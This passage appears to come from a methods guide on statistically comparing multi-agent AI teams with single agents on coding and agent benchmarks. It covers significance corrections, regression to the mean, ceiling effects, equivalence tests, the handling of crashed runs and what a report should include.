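| Team | p-value | Threshold | Significant? |
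|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.004 | 0.05 / 4 = 0.0125 | Yes |
| B | 0.015 | 0.05 / 3 = 0.0167 | Yes |
| C | 0.030 | 0.05 / 2 = 0.025 | No |
| D | 0.200 | The procedure has stopped | No |

Without the correction, team C would also count as an improvement.

The correction doesn't change Vals AI's main result, because the smallest of its four p-values was 0.005, well below the corrected threshold of 0.0125. It mattered in TeamBench's study of prompt-only and enforced roles, where the correction raised the smallest p-value from 0.038 to 0.113.

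Researchers have to decide which comparisons to correct for together. Someone who compares five teams on three suites with two models has 30 comparisons, and a claim that "teams help" based on the best one should hold after correcting for all 30. This correction requires a larger study. Kotawala calculates that a Bonferroni correction for 40 comparisons multiplies the required number of questions by about 2.1. A researcher who cares mainly about one team can avoid most of this increase by naming that team's comparison as the main one before the study starts.

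The winner's measured uplift still includes luck after a significance correction. As with tuning, running the winner on new tasks gives a fairer estimate.

Nguyen did this with three changes to a small coding agent. Each had led its group of candidates on 48 screening tasks, and each then had one chance to beat the unchanged agent on new tasks:

| Candidate | Lead on screening tasks | Gain on new tasks | One-sided p |
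|---|---|---|---|
| First | +6.2 points | −0.35 points | 0.60 |
| Second | +1.0 points | −0.39 points | 0.60 |
| Third | +5.2 points | +4.10 points | 0.04 |

None of the three candidates met the standard Nguyen had set, which included a one-sided p-value of 0.025 or less. The first candidate's 6.2-point lead disappeared. The third may still be a real improvement, since a gain of 4.10 points with p = 0.04 is inconclusive rather than negative.

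A multi-agent setup's small advantage disappeared in the same way. In an earlier experiment with a larger model, Nguyen had a lead agent pass each task to a coding agent with its own conversation. This pair solved 20 of 30 tasks, and an ordinary single agent solved 17. On 40 new tasks, a revised version of the pair solved 19 and the single agent solved 20.

If there are no new tasks, the researcher can still account for the selection of the best team in the significance test. With ten teams and one single agent, they shuffle the eleven scores within each task, pick the best team again, and record its lead over the single agent. After 10,000 shuffles, the p-value is the share of shuffles in which that lead is at least as large as the observed one. The test is then fair, but the observed lead is still an overestimate.

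### Fixing the analysis in advance

A researcher who tests only a few teams can also get a false positive by making choices after seeing the results. Nguyen simulated this before using the rule for approving candidates. The rule approved candidates with no real effect at most 1.9% of the time. When the simulated researcher was allowed to drop the worst tasks after seeing the outcomes, the rule approved 32% of these candidates on the smaller set of tasks and 41% on the larger one.

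Dropping tasks can bias the comparison even when each removal seems reasonable. A researcher may remove a task because the team failed an over-strict test, without looking as hard at the tasks that the single agent failed. Checking the tests before running either setup prevents this, as does having someone check them without knowing which setup failed.

Adding tasks until the result becomes significant makes a false positive more likely, because each new look at the p-value is another chance for one. Kotawala describes tests that stay valid however often the researcher looks, but on MMLU-Pro they required about 2.15 times as many questions as a test with a fixed sample size. Most team comparisons will need fewer tasks if the researcher chooses the number in advance and stops there.

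A plan for a team comparison can fit on one page. It should name the main team and baseline, the suite version, the score, the number of tasks and runs, and the smallest uplift that matters. It should also state the test, whether resampling is by task or by repository, the correction for any other comparisons, and what happens to runs that crash.

Researchers can still explore the data afterwards, as long as they say so. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka label each of their main results, for example as planned, exploratory or retrospective. The improvement from the larger model was a planned comparison. They noticed only later that one agent seemed to benefit more than the others, and they describe that result as exploratory even though two of the three contrasts between agents remained significant after a Holm correction.

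## Finding which tasks the gain comes from

An average uplift near zero can mean that a team makes no difference, or that it gains on some tasks and loses on others. If a team gains 20 points on half of a suite and loses 20 on the other half, its average uplift is zero. A developer who could tell the halves apart in advance would use the team only on the first half and gain 10 points on average across the suite.

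Results on single tasks are a poor guide to where a team helps, because the difference between the team's score and the single agent's often doesn't repeat. When Lyu and colleagues ran their ProgramBench comparison twice with GPT-5.6 Sol, the team's gain on quinn, a network protocol library, was 1.0 point the first time and 28.4 the second. On ripsecrets, it went from +2.6 to −15.7. Researchers therefore usually compare groups of tasks, but a badly chosen grouping can make chance differences look like a convincing pattern.

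### TeamBench's split by single-agent score

Kim, Kim and colleagues divided their 155 tasks into fifths by the single agent's score. The multi-agent team scored 15.7 points higher than the single agent in the lowest fifth (where the single agent scored 0 to 22), 8.8 points higher in the next fifth, and 6.8 to 10.1 points lower in each of the other three.

They explain that the Planner's guidance outweighs the Verifier's mistakes on tasks where a single agent struggles. On tasks where a single agent would do well, they say, the Executor is often already close to a passing solution, and "Verifier edits" make it worse. But the Verifier had no permission to edit code in these runs, so any harm it did must have come from its feedback to the Executor.

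One example comes from a Django bug report. The Verifier asked for an unnecessary safeguard, and the Executor overcorrected and broke a test. The full team scored 25 on this task, compared with 33 for the team without a Verifier. But the single agent also scored 25, which puts the task in the second-lowest fifth, where teams gained on average. The example shows how a Verifier can make a team's result worse, but it doesn't explain the losses on tasks that a single agent handles well.

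### How luck produces the same pattern

Suppose a suite has 100 tasks with binary scoring, and both setups have a 50% chance of passing each one. Each setup runs once. Grouping the tasks by the single agent's result typically gives this:

| Tasks | Number | Single agent | Team | Apparent uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent failed | 50 | 0 | 50 | +50 |
| Single agent passed | 50 | 100 | 50 | −50 |
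| All | 100 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

The two setups are equally good and all the tasks are equally hard, but regression to the mean makes the team seem to do better than the single agent on hard tasks and worse on easy ones. The tasks that seem hard are the ones on which the single agent was unlucky. The team's luck is independent, so it scores its usual 50 on them.

With real suites the effect is smaller, because tasks do differ in difficulty and a low score is only partly bad luck. If the two setups are equally good on every task, the expected size is roughly:

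$$\text{apparent uplift} = (1 - r) \times (\text{overall mean} - \text{group mean})$$

Both means are calculated from the single agent's scores, and *r* is the correlation between two of its runs across the tasks. In the example, *r* is 0, which gives the full 50 points.

The results of Samway and colleagues show what to expect on ProgramBench. Two runs of their guided single agent had a correlation of 0.90, and its scores had a standard deviation of about 22 points across tasks. The lowest fifth would average about 30 points below the mean, so grouping by a single run would create an apparent gain of about 3 points there and a similar loss in the highest fifth. That is more than half of their team's overall uplift of 5.4 points. (They avoided the problem by grouping tasks in another way.)

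### Could luck explain TeamBench's result?

To rule this out, Kim, Kim and colleagues would have needed one set of single-agent runs to sort the tasks and another to calculate the uplift, and they don't describe a separate set. Their release contains 1,165 runs across the experiment's five conditions, or 233 per condition if they are spread evenly. That is enough to run about half of the 155 tasks twice, but the paper doesn't mention using the extra runs to sort the tasks.

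They also don't report how closely two runs of the single agent agree, but a correlation of about 0.7 would be enough to produce most of the pattern. With that correlation and the overall mean of about 59, luck alone would give the team an apparent gain of about 14 points in the lowest fifth if that fifth averaged 11, and an apparent loss of about 11 points in the highest fifth if it averaged 95. The reported figures are +15.7 and −9.0.

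A correlation that low is plausible. In TeamBench's mixed-model experiment, pass-or-fail results changed between seeds often enough to imply a correlation of only about 0.3. Partial scores from repeated runs of the same task should agree more closely.

Luck doesn't explain the whole pattern. In the middle fifth, the single agent's scores should be close to average, so luck alone should produce an apparent uplift close to zero. The team lost at least 6.8 points there, so some of the losses may be real.

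Kim, Kim and colleagues could test the Verifier explanation more cleanly with the same data by comparing the full team with the team that has no Verifier within each fifth. This comparison doesn't use the single agent's score, so chance variation in that score can't distort the result. If Verifiers do the most harm on tasks that a single agent handles well, the full team should fall furthest behind the team without a Verifier in the highest fifths.

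### A correlation and a threshold with the same weakness

Kim, Kim and colleagues also considered whether teams help because the Planner passes on information from the specification. If so, they reasoned, the team's uplift should be largest where the specification helps a single agent most. Across 472 model-task pairs, they instead found a negative correlation between the two (−0.45, p < 10<sup>−24</sup>) and concluded that passing on the specification could not explain the pattern by itself.

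The two quantities are Solo − Restricted and Team − Solo, so a lucky Solo run raises the first and lowers the second. If neither the specification nor the team made any difference, and the three scores on a task differed only by equal amounts of independent luck, the correlation would be −0.5. The observed correlation of −0.45 is therefore about what luck alone would produce. The tiny p-value rules out a correlation of zero, but zero is the wrong comparison. The explanation that Kim, Kim and colleagues rejected is still open.

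Kim, Kim and colleagues fitted a curve to the team's uplift against the Solo score on the same 472 pairs. The curve explains 60% of the variation in uplift, and a straight line explains 40%. But a straight line would explain 50% in the example with 100 identical tasks, where there is no real effect. The curve also peaks at a Solo score of 54 rather than on the hardest tasks. They say that the two analyses answer different questions on different sets of tasks, but the analyses still give different answers about when to use a team.

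The comparison of models has a similar problem. On the leaderboard, models with low Solo scores often gained more from a team. Across all 13 models, the correlation between the Solo pass rate and the uplift is −0.30, calculated from the published figures. If ability is measured by the Restricted pass rate instead, the correlation is +0.52. Thirteen models are too few to be conclusive, and the positive correlation depends heavily on a few weak models that struggled with tool calls. Still, the correlation changes sign when the shared score is removed, so the leaderboard pattern is not good evidence that weak single agents benefit more from teams.

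Luck in the single agent's score could also help explain why Kim and colleagues found that teams stop helping once the single agent solves about 45% of the tasks. Averaging over a benchmark removes much of this luck, but some remains with only 20 tasks. If 11.5% of results change between two runs, as in the web development study described earlier, a score on 20 tasks has a standard deviation of about 5 points from run to run. A single agent that averages 45 could easily score 50 on one run, which would make every team look 5 points worse by comparison.

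The threshold also doesn't predict well which of their own benchmarks teams do better on. Single agents averaged about 35 on both the financial tasks and Terminal-Bench, but the best team gained 28 points on the financial tasks and three of the four teams lost points on Terminal-Bench. The type of work seems to matter more here than the single agent's score.

### Grouping without the single agent's own luck

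The simplest remedy is to run the single agent twice, using the first run to form the groups and the second to calculate the uplift. In the example with 100 identical tasks, the single agent would pass about half the tasks in each group on its second run. The team would also pass about half, so the uplift would be about zero in both groups. The extra run uses the cheaper setup. To make full use of the data, the tester can then swap the roles of the two runs, repeat the calculation and average the results.

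Groups based on one run still contain some misplaced tasks, so a real trend will look weaker than it is. Averaging several runs to form the groups reduces this problem.

Tasks can also be grouped by another model's scores, because the random variation in those scores is independent of the runs being compared. Of TeamBench's 155 tasks, 75 are also on the leaderboard, where 12 other models each attempted them alone. Kim, Kim and colleagues could use those scores to regroup the 75 tasks without new runs.

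This can be tried on ProgramBench because Lyu and colleagues publish scores for each task. The next table shows the uplift of GPT-6.1 Sol's team on 29 tasks, grouped first by that model's single-agent score and then by the score of the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Tasks grouped by | Lowest ten, mean (median) | Middle nine, mean (median) | Highest ten, mean (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol's own single-agent score | +13.1 (+8.8) | +3.2 (+1.7) | −1.9 (+0.6) |
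| GPT-5.6 Sol's single-agent score | +2.8 (+8.4) | +11.3 (+1.7) | +1.3 (+0.6) |

Going by the means in the first row, the team helps a lot on hard tasks and hurts on easy ones. That pattern disappears in the second row, mainly because two tasks change groups. On hush, GPT-6.1 Sol's single agent scored 13.0, while the older model's scored 91.1. On quinn, GPT-6.1 Sol's single agent scored 96.7 and the team scored 68.4.

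The medians barely change. A typical task in the lowest group gains more than 8 points under either grouping, so the larger gain on hard tasks is probably real for this model.

The third option is a property fixed before any runs, such as the size of the original program, its programming language or the type of task. A property like this is also more useful to a developer, who can't know a single agent's hidden-test score when deciding whether to use a team of agents.

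TeamBench groups its tasks into categories. The team's average uplift was highest for testing, specification and policy tasks, and lowest for pipeline, incident response and multi-language tasks. But some categories contain only three tasks, and there are so many categories that a few will stand out by chance. The team also beat the single agent by 55 points on the folder-layout task, even though that task is in the multi-language category.

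### When one task moves the average

GPT-6.1 Sol's mean uplift on the full set of 30 ProgramBench tasks was 4.7 points, and 2.5 of those points came from one task, Hush, where the team scored 87.7. The median uplift was 1.5 points.

Of the 29 tasks with published scores, the two systems scored differently on 26, and the team scored higher on 22 of those. But the paired 95% interval for the mean difference across all 29 runs from about −1 to +10 points. This is good evidence that this team usually does slightly better, but much weaker evidence that it gains as much as 5 points on average.

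A single task can also hide a gain. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the mean uplift was 1.2 points, but on errcheck the team scored 35 and the single agent 85. Without that task, the mean uplift would have been 3.0 points.

One of the main conclusions of Lyu and colleagues is that teams help less as models improve, but this decline is much smaller without the quinn task. Leaving it out changes the mean gains on the hard tasks over the three model generations from 8.8, 6.0 and 2.8 points to 8.1, 7.1 and 4.9. The newest model's team did badly on quinn partly because a subagent had added a module that made every client call wait 30 seconds.

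The main result should include tasks where a single agent produces a program that barely works. That is a serious failure for a user, and if it happens on one task in 30, avoiding it may be a good reason to pay for a team. The median barely reflects this benefit. A tester can report the ordinary mean along with the median and a second mean that excludes the most influential task.

Further runs would show whether the single agent's failure on hush was due to chance. The tester should repeat both setups on every task and average the results. If the tester reran only the tasks where the team won by a lot and replaced the old scores, those wins would usually shrink, while the team's unlucky losses would remain.

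### Do teams help more on hard tasks?

Lyu et al. and Samway et al. both grouped tasks by difficulty levels fixed in advance, so regression to the mean doesn't affect their groupings. Yet they reached opposite conclusions on the same benchmark.

Lyu and colleagues used the benchmarks' own difficulty ratings, which depend on the size of the original source code. ProgramBench counts lines of code and the other software a program needs to run, while NL2Repo counts only lines of code. These are the median uplifts on the ten hard tasks and the twenty others:

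| Benchmark and model | Hard tasks | Easy and medium tasks |
|---|---|---|
| ProgramBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | +2.0 | +1.7 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6 Sol | +5.6 | +0.6 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6.1 Sol | +8.4 | +1.0 |
| NL2Repo, GPT-5.6 Sol | +1.1 | +3.3 |

They suggest that the gain isn't larger on hard NL2Repo tasks because the agents have no reference program to check against. That may be right, but with the same model, the gain on ProgramBench is also almost the same for hard tasks as for the others. The contrast between the two benchmarks is based on gaps of 0.3 and 2.2 points, from groups of ten and twenty tasks. It could be noise, since two runs on the same ProgramBench task differ by about 7 points on average.

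The ProgramBench result also depends on using medians. With GPT-6.1 Sol, the team's mean uplift was about 3 points on the hard tasks and 6 on the others, because the hard group includes the task quinn and the other group includes hush.

Program size is only a rough measure of difficulty. The benchmark's hard group includes jsonschema, but GPT-6.1 Sol's single agent scored 98.1 on it. The same agent scored 6.8 on cppcheck, which is not in that group.

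The smaller test with Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code showed a stronger pattern. On three of the ten ProgramBench tasks, all of them hard, the team finished 12.6 to 18.6 points ahead, which accounts for nearly all of its average gain. On six other tasks, the two setups finished within 2 points. But the lead agent started at most two subagents on those six tasks, compared with 4 to 13 on the hard ones, which may partly explain why the team gained little on easier tasks.

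Samway and colleagues found that a team's gain generally shrinks from easy to hard tasks. Their easy, medium and hard tiers also appear to be ProgramBench's own ratings, in which case different definitions of difficulty can't explain the disagreement. The trend reversed when the lead agent delegated only the writing of code, and those teams generally did worst on easy tasks.

### Ceiling effects

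The scores fit the earlier suggestion that single agents in the minimal harness stop too soon to finish even easy programs. In Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol's single agent scored about 90 on the median easy or medium task, so even a perfect team could have added only about 10 points. In the minimal harness, the guided single agent averaged 57.7 over all 200 tasks, which probably left much more room for a team to improve the score on the easy ones.

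The ceiling also leaves a team more room to lose points than to gain them on tasks where the single agent did well. In TeamBench's highest fifth, where the single agent scored 90 or more, a team could gain at most 10 points on a task but lose 90 or more. In the lowest fifth, it could lose at most 22 and gain at least 78. A team with a few large, random failures would therefore tend to lose points on the tasks where the single agent did best, even if its Verifier did nothing wrong.

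A task on which both setups score close to 100 is little help in telling which is better. Lyu and colleagues ran the quinn task for several hours with GPT-5.6 Sol. The single agent finished at 99.0 and the team at 98.9, so the researchers left quinn out of their analysis of long runs. It is better to choose which tasks to exclude before the comparison, using older scores, so that the result can't influence the choice.

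Another way to allow for the ceiling is to divide the gain by the points the single agent missed. In the regrouped data for GPT-6.1 Sol, the team gained an average of 1.3 points on the ten tasks that were easiest for the older model. The single agent averaged 96.2 on those tasks, so the team recovered about a third of the missing points. On the ten hardest, the mean gain of 2.8 points was about 8% of what was missing. By this measure, the team helped more on easy tasks, even though its typical gain in points was larger on hard ones.

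The tester should calculate this share from the totals for a whole group of tasks, because on one task where the single agent scores 99, a half-point change in the team's score would change the share by 50 percentage points.

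## Reporting the gain with its uncertainty and cost

A multi-agent team can outscore a single agent on average and still do worse on almost half of the tasks where their scores differ. *MAC-Bench* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides enough detail to show this. It compares a single agent with four multi-agent teams on 48 tasks, half in software engineering and half in business operations. Each task has several goals, and the progress score is the share of goals met.

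The best of the four teams, Meta-Team, uses a planner, a developer and a reviewer for software tasks. These are its results with the model DeepSeek-Flash, from one run per task:

| | Single agent | Meta-Team |
|---|---|---|
| Mean progress score | 21.88 | 23.88 |
| Tasks fully resolved | 3 | 2 |
| Median tokens per task | 13.38 million | 14.49 million |
| Median model calls per task | 222 | 297.5 |
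| Runs that hit the token limit | 34 | 35 |
| Runs that ended normally | 8 | 13 |
| Runs that stopped for other reasons, such as errors | 6 | 0 |

The gain is 2.00 points, with a 95% interval from −6.14 to 10.05. Meta-Team did better on 15 tasks, tied on 20 and did worse on 13. If a fair coin toss decided each of the 28 untied tasks, a split at least this uneven would occur about 85% of the time.

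The interval implies a standard error of about 4.1 points, so a suite of this size can reliably detect only gains of about 12 points or more. Detecting a 2-point gain would take roughly 1,600 tasks. The data are compatible with a useful gain, a substantial loss, or no difference.

Other numbers in the table affect how to interpret the team's 2-point lead. The single agent fully resolved one more task than the team, although that order reversed with a second model, GPT-6 Luna. Both setups used a similar number of tokens, so extra compute is a less likely explanation here than in most team comparisons. But six single-agent runs stopped for reasons other than the token limit or a normal ending, and the table doesn't give their scores. If all six scored zero, and rerunning them had matched the single agent's average on the other tasks, its mean would have been 25.0, higher than the team's.

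The settings also matter because Meta-Team adapted on separate development tasks before the test, and each of its replies could initially be up to four times as long as the single agent's.

Chen and colleagues put the interval in an appendix and mention only Meta-Team's lead in their conclusion. They still reported more than is usual. *FlyAOC* (2026) lists SWE-bench and four other influential agent benchmarks whose papers gave scores without formal confidence intervals. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) covers eight agent benchmarks, and none of their papers reported the cost of running the agents.

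### Points and percentages

Kim and colleagues reported an 80.8% gain on financial tasks, where a team with a lead agent raised the score from 0.349 to 0.631. The same gain can be given as 28.2 points or as 43% fewer failures. All three figures are correct, but a reader who sees only "80.8%" can't tell whether the team solves most of the tasks or very few.

Relative changes also treat gains and losses unequally. On PlanCraft, a set of planning tasks in Minecraft, the same type of team fell from 0.568 to 0.282, a loss of 28.6 points. The gain and the loss are almost the same size in points and average −0.2. As relative changes, they are +80.8% and −50.3% and average about +15%. The relative gain is larger because it started from a lower score.

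A low starting score can make a weaker result look stronger. With Anthropic's models, the team's score on the financial tasks rose from 0.280 to 0.636, or 127%. With OpenAI's models, it rose from 0.465 to 0.79, or 70%. The gains in points are close (35.6 and 32.5), and the OpenAI team finished 15 points higher.

The simplest solution is to print both scores and the difference in points. Anyone who prefers a percentage can then calculate it.

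Kim and colleagues also averaged the relative changes over all six benchmarks and four kinds of team. They reported a mean of −0.3% with a "95% CI" from −58.7% to +77.2%. Those limits match the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the 24 separate changes, so they describe how much the results vary across benchmarks and teams, not how precisely the study measured the average. An interval for the average would be much narrower. Treating the 24 changes as independent gives about 15 percentage points either way, but the right interval is wider than that because the four teams on each benchmark share a baseline. A report should label each interval with the quantity it covers.

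### Averaging over suites of different sizes

When a comparison covers several suites, the tester can pool all the tasks or average the results of the suites. Here is an invented example with partial scoring:

| | Tasks | Single agent | Team | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixes | 180 | 70.0 | 67.0 | −3.0 |
| Whole programs | 20 | 40.0 | 55.0 | +15.0 |
| All tasks pooled | 200 | 67.0 | 65.8 | −1.2 |
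| Average of the two suites | | 55.0 | 61.0 | +6.0 |

The pooled uplift is (180 × −3 + 20 × 15) / 200, or −1.2 points, while the unweighted average of the two suites is (−3 + 15) / 2, or +6 points. A report could therefore use the same runs to claim that the team is worse or that it is better.

Pooling gives every task equal weight, so the bug fixes dominate. Averaging the suites gives each whole program nine times the weight of a bug fix. Neither choice is generally right, because the number of tasks in a suite mostly reflects how many its creators could build. A developer who spends three quarters of the budget on bug fixes could weight the suites by those proportions, for a gain of 0.75 × −3 + 0.25 × 15, or +1.5 points.

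The choice of average also affects precision. If the paired differences vary equally in both suites, the interval for the suite average is about 1.7 times as wide as the pooled one, because 20 tasks determine half of the result. A tester should report each suite separately, choose the main average before the runs, and calculate its interval with the same weights.

MAC-Bench avoids this problem because each of its six categories has eight tasks. The category results are still informative because they vary widely. With DeepSeek-Flash, Meta-Team lost 22 points on financial management and gained 14 on project management. On the 24 software tasks alone, it led by 3.6 points.

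### Why "not significant" does not mean "no difference"

Nguyen reports non-significant results as "no difference was detected" and adds that none of the experiments was large enough to show that two agents are equal. In one experiment, six configurations of an agent each solved between 37 and 44 of the same 70 tasks. No pair differed significantly, but a gap of seven tasks would matter to most users if it were real.

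The equivalence margin is the largest difference that a tester decides in advance is too small to matter. The tester then uses two one-sided tests (TOST) to check whether the data rule out both a loss and a gain larger than the margin. Both tests succeed at the 5% level if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test leaves 5% in one tail.

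Suppose the margin is 3 points and the paired differences have a standard deviation of 18, as in the Vals AI comparison. Two studies of different sizes both measure an uplift of 0.4 points:

| | 50 tasks | 270 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| 95% interval | −4.6 to +5.4 | −1.7 to +2.5 |
| 90% interval | −3.8 to +4.6 | −1.4 to +2.2 |
| Larger of the two one-sided p-values | 0.15 | 0.009 |
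| Conclusion | Inconclusive | Equivalent within 3 points |

Neither study finds a significant uplift, but only the larger one shows that any difference is probably too small to matter. If the two setups really were equal, a tester would need about 310 tasks for an 80% chance of showing it with this margin.

A difference can also be statistically significant but negligible in practice. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a study of how agent setups change scores on safety benchmarks, used an equivalence margin of 2 points, chosen as the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a deployment decision. One single-agent setup differed significantly from the baseline (corrected p = 0.017) but was still equivalent to it within that margin. On separate benchmarks, only 4 of 12 comparisons met the standard for equivalence.

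The conclusion depends on the margin, so the tester has to justify it. *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (2026) examines agents that pass each other internal model data instead of text. The researchers set a margin of 2.8 points, based on the system's overall gain. On a set of medical questions, the interval ran from −1.34 to +2.14, which is inside the margin. But the system gained only 0.3 points on those questions, and the interval cannot rule out an effect that small. The researchers therefore claimed equivalence only within 2.8 points.

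Choosing the equivalence margin after seeing the data weakens a claim of equivalence. For Claude Opus 5.5 at medium effort, the Vals AI result converts to a 90% interval of about −2.7 to +2.0, which would fit within a margin of 3 points. A reader who picks 3 points now can say that larger effects are unlikely, but has not run a planned equivalence test. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) makes the same distinction and describes results with very wide bounds as inconclusive.

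Someone deciding whether to pay for a multi-agent team may need only the upper limit of the interval for its gain. If the team is worth its price only for a gain of at least 5 points, an upper limit below 5 is enough to decide against it, even if the interval extends far below zero.

### Crashes, timeouts and excluded runs

Suppose each setup attempts 100 tasks, each scored pass or fail. The team passes 66 and crashes on 10, while the single agent passes 60 and crashes on 2. If crashes count as failures, the uplift is 6 points. If the tester drops the crashed runs, the team passes 66 of 90 (73.3%) and the single agent 60 of 98 (61.2%), and the uplift rises to 12.1 points.

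The difference arises because the second rule doesn't penalize the team for crashing more often. Whether a crash should be penalized depends on its cause. If the team's subagents fill the container's memory, the team caused the crash and the run should count, but an outage at the model provider isn't evidence about either setup.

*Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) replaced a run when the test setup rather than the agent decided the outcome. The new run used the same configuration, task and repeat number. The paper also reports the counts for each configuration. Of the 882 runs in one configuration, the researchers repeated none, could not measure 19, and excluded 10 at least partly because of errors by a simulated user.

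Some of their tasks present a hazard only after the agent writes an email. When the agent never wrote one, they counted that as the agent's own outcome. By the same logic, runs in which the lead agent never starts a subagent belong in the team's average. Removing them would leave only the tasks on which the lead agent chose to delegate, which may differ from the rest.

Other cases are harder to classify. *BIABench* (2026), which tests agents that analyse biological images, kept crashes and timeouts in its results but excluded runs that the provider's safety filter blocked. That seems reasonable for measuring scientific skill, but a blocked run is still a failure for someone choosing a product, and a team of agents that sends more requests may trigger the filter more often. The tester can calculate the uplift under both rules and report both results if they differ noticeably.

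Testers also need to limit which runs they repeat. *ClawProBench* (2026) allows repeats only after provider or harness failures, because repeating runs with disappointing scores would raise the average. If one of these failed runs can't be repeated, the tester has to drop the other setup's result on that task too, to keep the comparison paired.

### What to include

A reader needs the following information to judge an uplift:

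| Information | What it lets the reader check |
|---|---|
| Both scores and the grading rule | How good either setup is, and what counts as success |
| Uplift in points, with its paired interval | Whether chance could explain the gain |
| Numbers of tasks, repositories and runs per task | Which sources of uncertainty the interval covers |
| Tasks better, tied and worse | Whether a few tasks account for the average |
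| Cost and time for each setup, and their ratios | What the gain costs |
| Score at equal cost | Which setup suits a limited budget |
| All baselines and teams tried | Whether one side received more tuning |
| Versions of the model, harness and suite | Whether the result applies to a current product |
| Crashes, timeouts, repeats and exclusions, by setup | Whether missing runs favour one side |

Miller also suggests printing the standard error in parentheses next to each score, along with the correlation between the two sets of scores. A reader can then calculate the paired standard error from the correlation and the two separate standard errors.

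A report needs to give more version detail than a product name. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI institutes, recommends recording the model version, provider, settings and exact version of the evaluation code. The provider matters because two companies can serve the same model with different context lengths or numerical precision. In the audit of twelve papers, none of the eight agent benchmarks identified its container image by digest, an identifier that changes whenever the image does.

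These records should describe the settings the agents actually used, not the planned ones, as *Evaluation Cards* (2026) recommends. The two can differ, as they did for the Claude Code team whose logs listed the wrong model.

A report should state where each cost figure comes from. *BIABench* takes some agents' costs from the provider's bills and calculates others by multiplying tokens by list prices, and it states which method applies to which agent. If a multi-agent team's cost comes from a bill and the single agent's from list prices, a discount on the bill could distort the ratio between them.

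*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, requires evaluators to state whether they also ran the test under substantially different conditions and, if so, to report each outcome. The same requirement would be useful when comparing single-agent and multi-agent systems, because it would cover any stronger single-agent baselines that evaluators tried but left out of the headline result.

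*What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's innovation department (ISED), also recommends disclosing conflicts of interest. Researchers often test multi-agent systems they designed themselves, and readers should know when they do.

### A model report

All of this can fit in a short summary, with the logs and task scores in a separate file. The following comparison is invented:

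> From 3 to 9 November 2026, we ran a team and a single agent twice each on 120 whole-program tasks (Suite 2.1). Both used Model M (October version, high effort) in Harness 1.4. Scores are the percentage of hidden tests passed. The team scored 71.1 and the single agent 68.0, a gain of 3.1 points (paired 95% interval 0.6 to 5.6). The team did better on 61 tasks, tied on 22 and did worse on 37. It cost $12.30 per task versus $4.10 (3.0 times) and took 29 minutes versus 38 (0.76 times). After spending $4 per task, the single agent had reached 65.8 and the team 38.0. We also ran the best of four stronger single agents, which we had chosen using other tasks. It reviewed its work twice and scored 70.4 at $11.90 per task. The team led it by 0.7 points (90% interval −1.2 to 2.6; planned margin 3 points). Four runs timed out (three team, one single agent), and we kept their scores. We repeated five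 runs after a provider outage and excluded none.

Each number supports a particular claim:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The team beats the ordinary single agent on tasks like these | Uplift of 3.1, with an interval above zero |
| The gain does not come from just a few tasks | 61 better, 37 worse |
| The team is a poor choice for a budget of $4 | 38.0 versus 65.8 |
| The gain is expensive | $8.20 more for 3.1 points, or 0.38 points per extra dollar |
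| The team finished sooner in these runs | 29 minutes versus 38, with no interval |
| One agent does about as well for similar money | Lead of 0.7, with a 90% interval inside the margin |
| Missing runs do not explain the gain | No exclusions, and all timeouts counted |

The stronger single agent recovered 2.4 of the 3.1 points without teammates, and no number in the report shows that dividing the work caused the gain. The team may still be useful because it finished sooner than the ordinary single agent, and some users would pay for that speed.

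### Limiting the claim

The interval in the model report covers variation between runs and between samples of similar tasks, but not a change of model, harness or kind of work. A headline such as "In November 2026, a team using Model M scored 3.1 points higher than an ordinary single agent on Suite 2.1, at three times the cost" is therefore more accurate than "Agent teams build better software", which goes well beyond the evidence.

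The date is needed because commercial harnesses and models change, sometimes without a new name. The model is needed because a team's gain on the same tasks can change from one model to the next, as it did across the three generations of GPT Sol. The suite is needed because a team that gains on whole programs may lose on bug fixes.

The claim should also name the multi-agent team. Chen and colleagues found that on MAC-Bench with DeepSeek-Flash, Meta-Team scored 2 points higher than the single agent, but the other three teams scored 14 to 16 points lower. A claim that multi-agent systems score higher, based on Meta-Team alone, would be wrong for those three teams.
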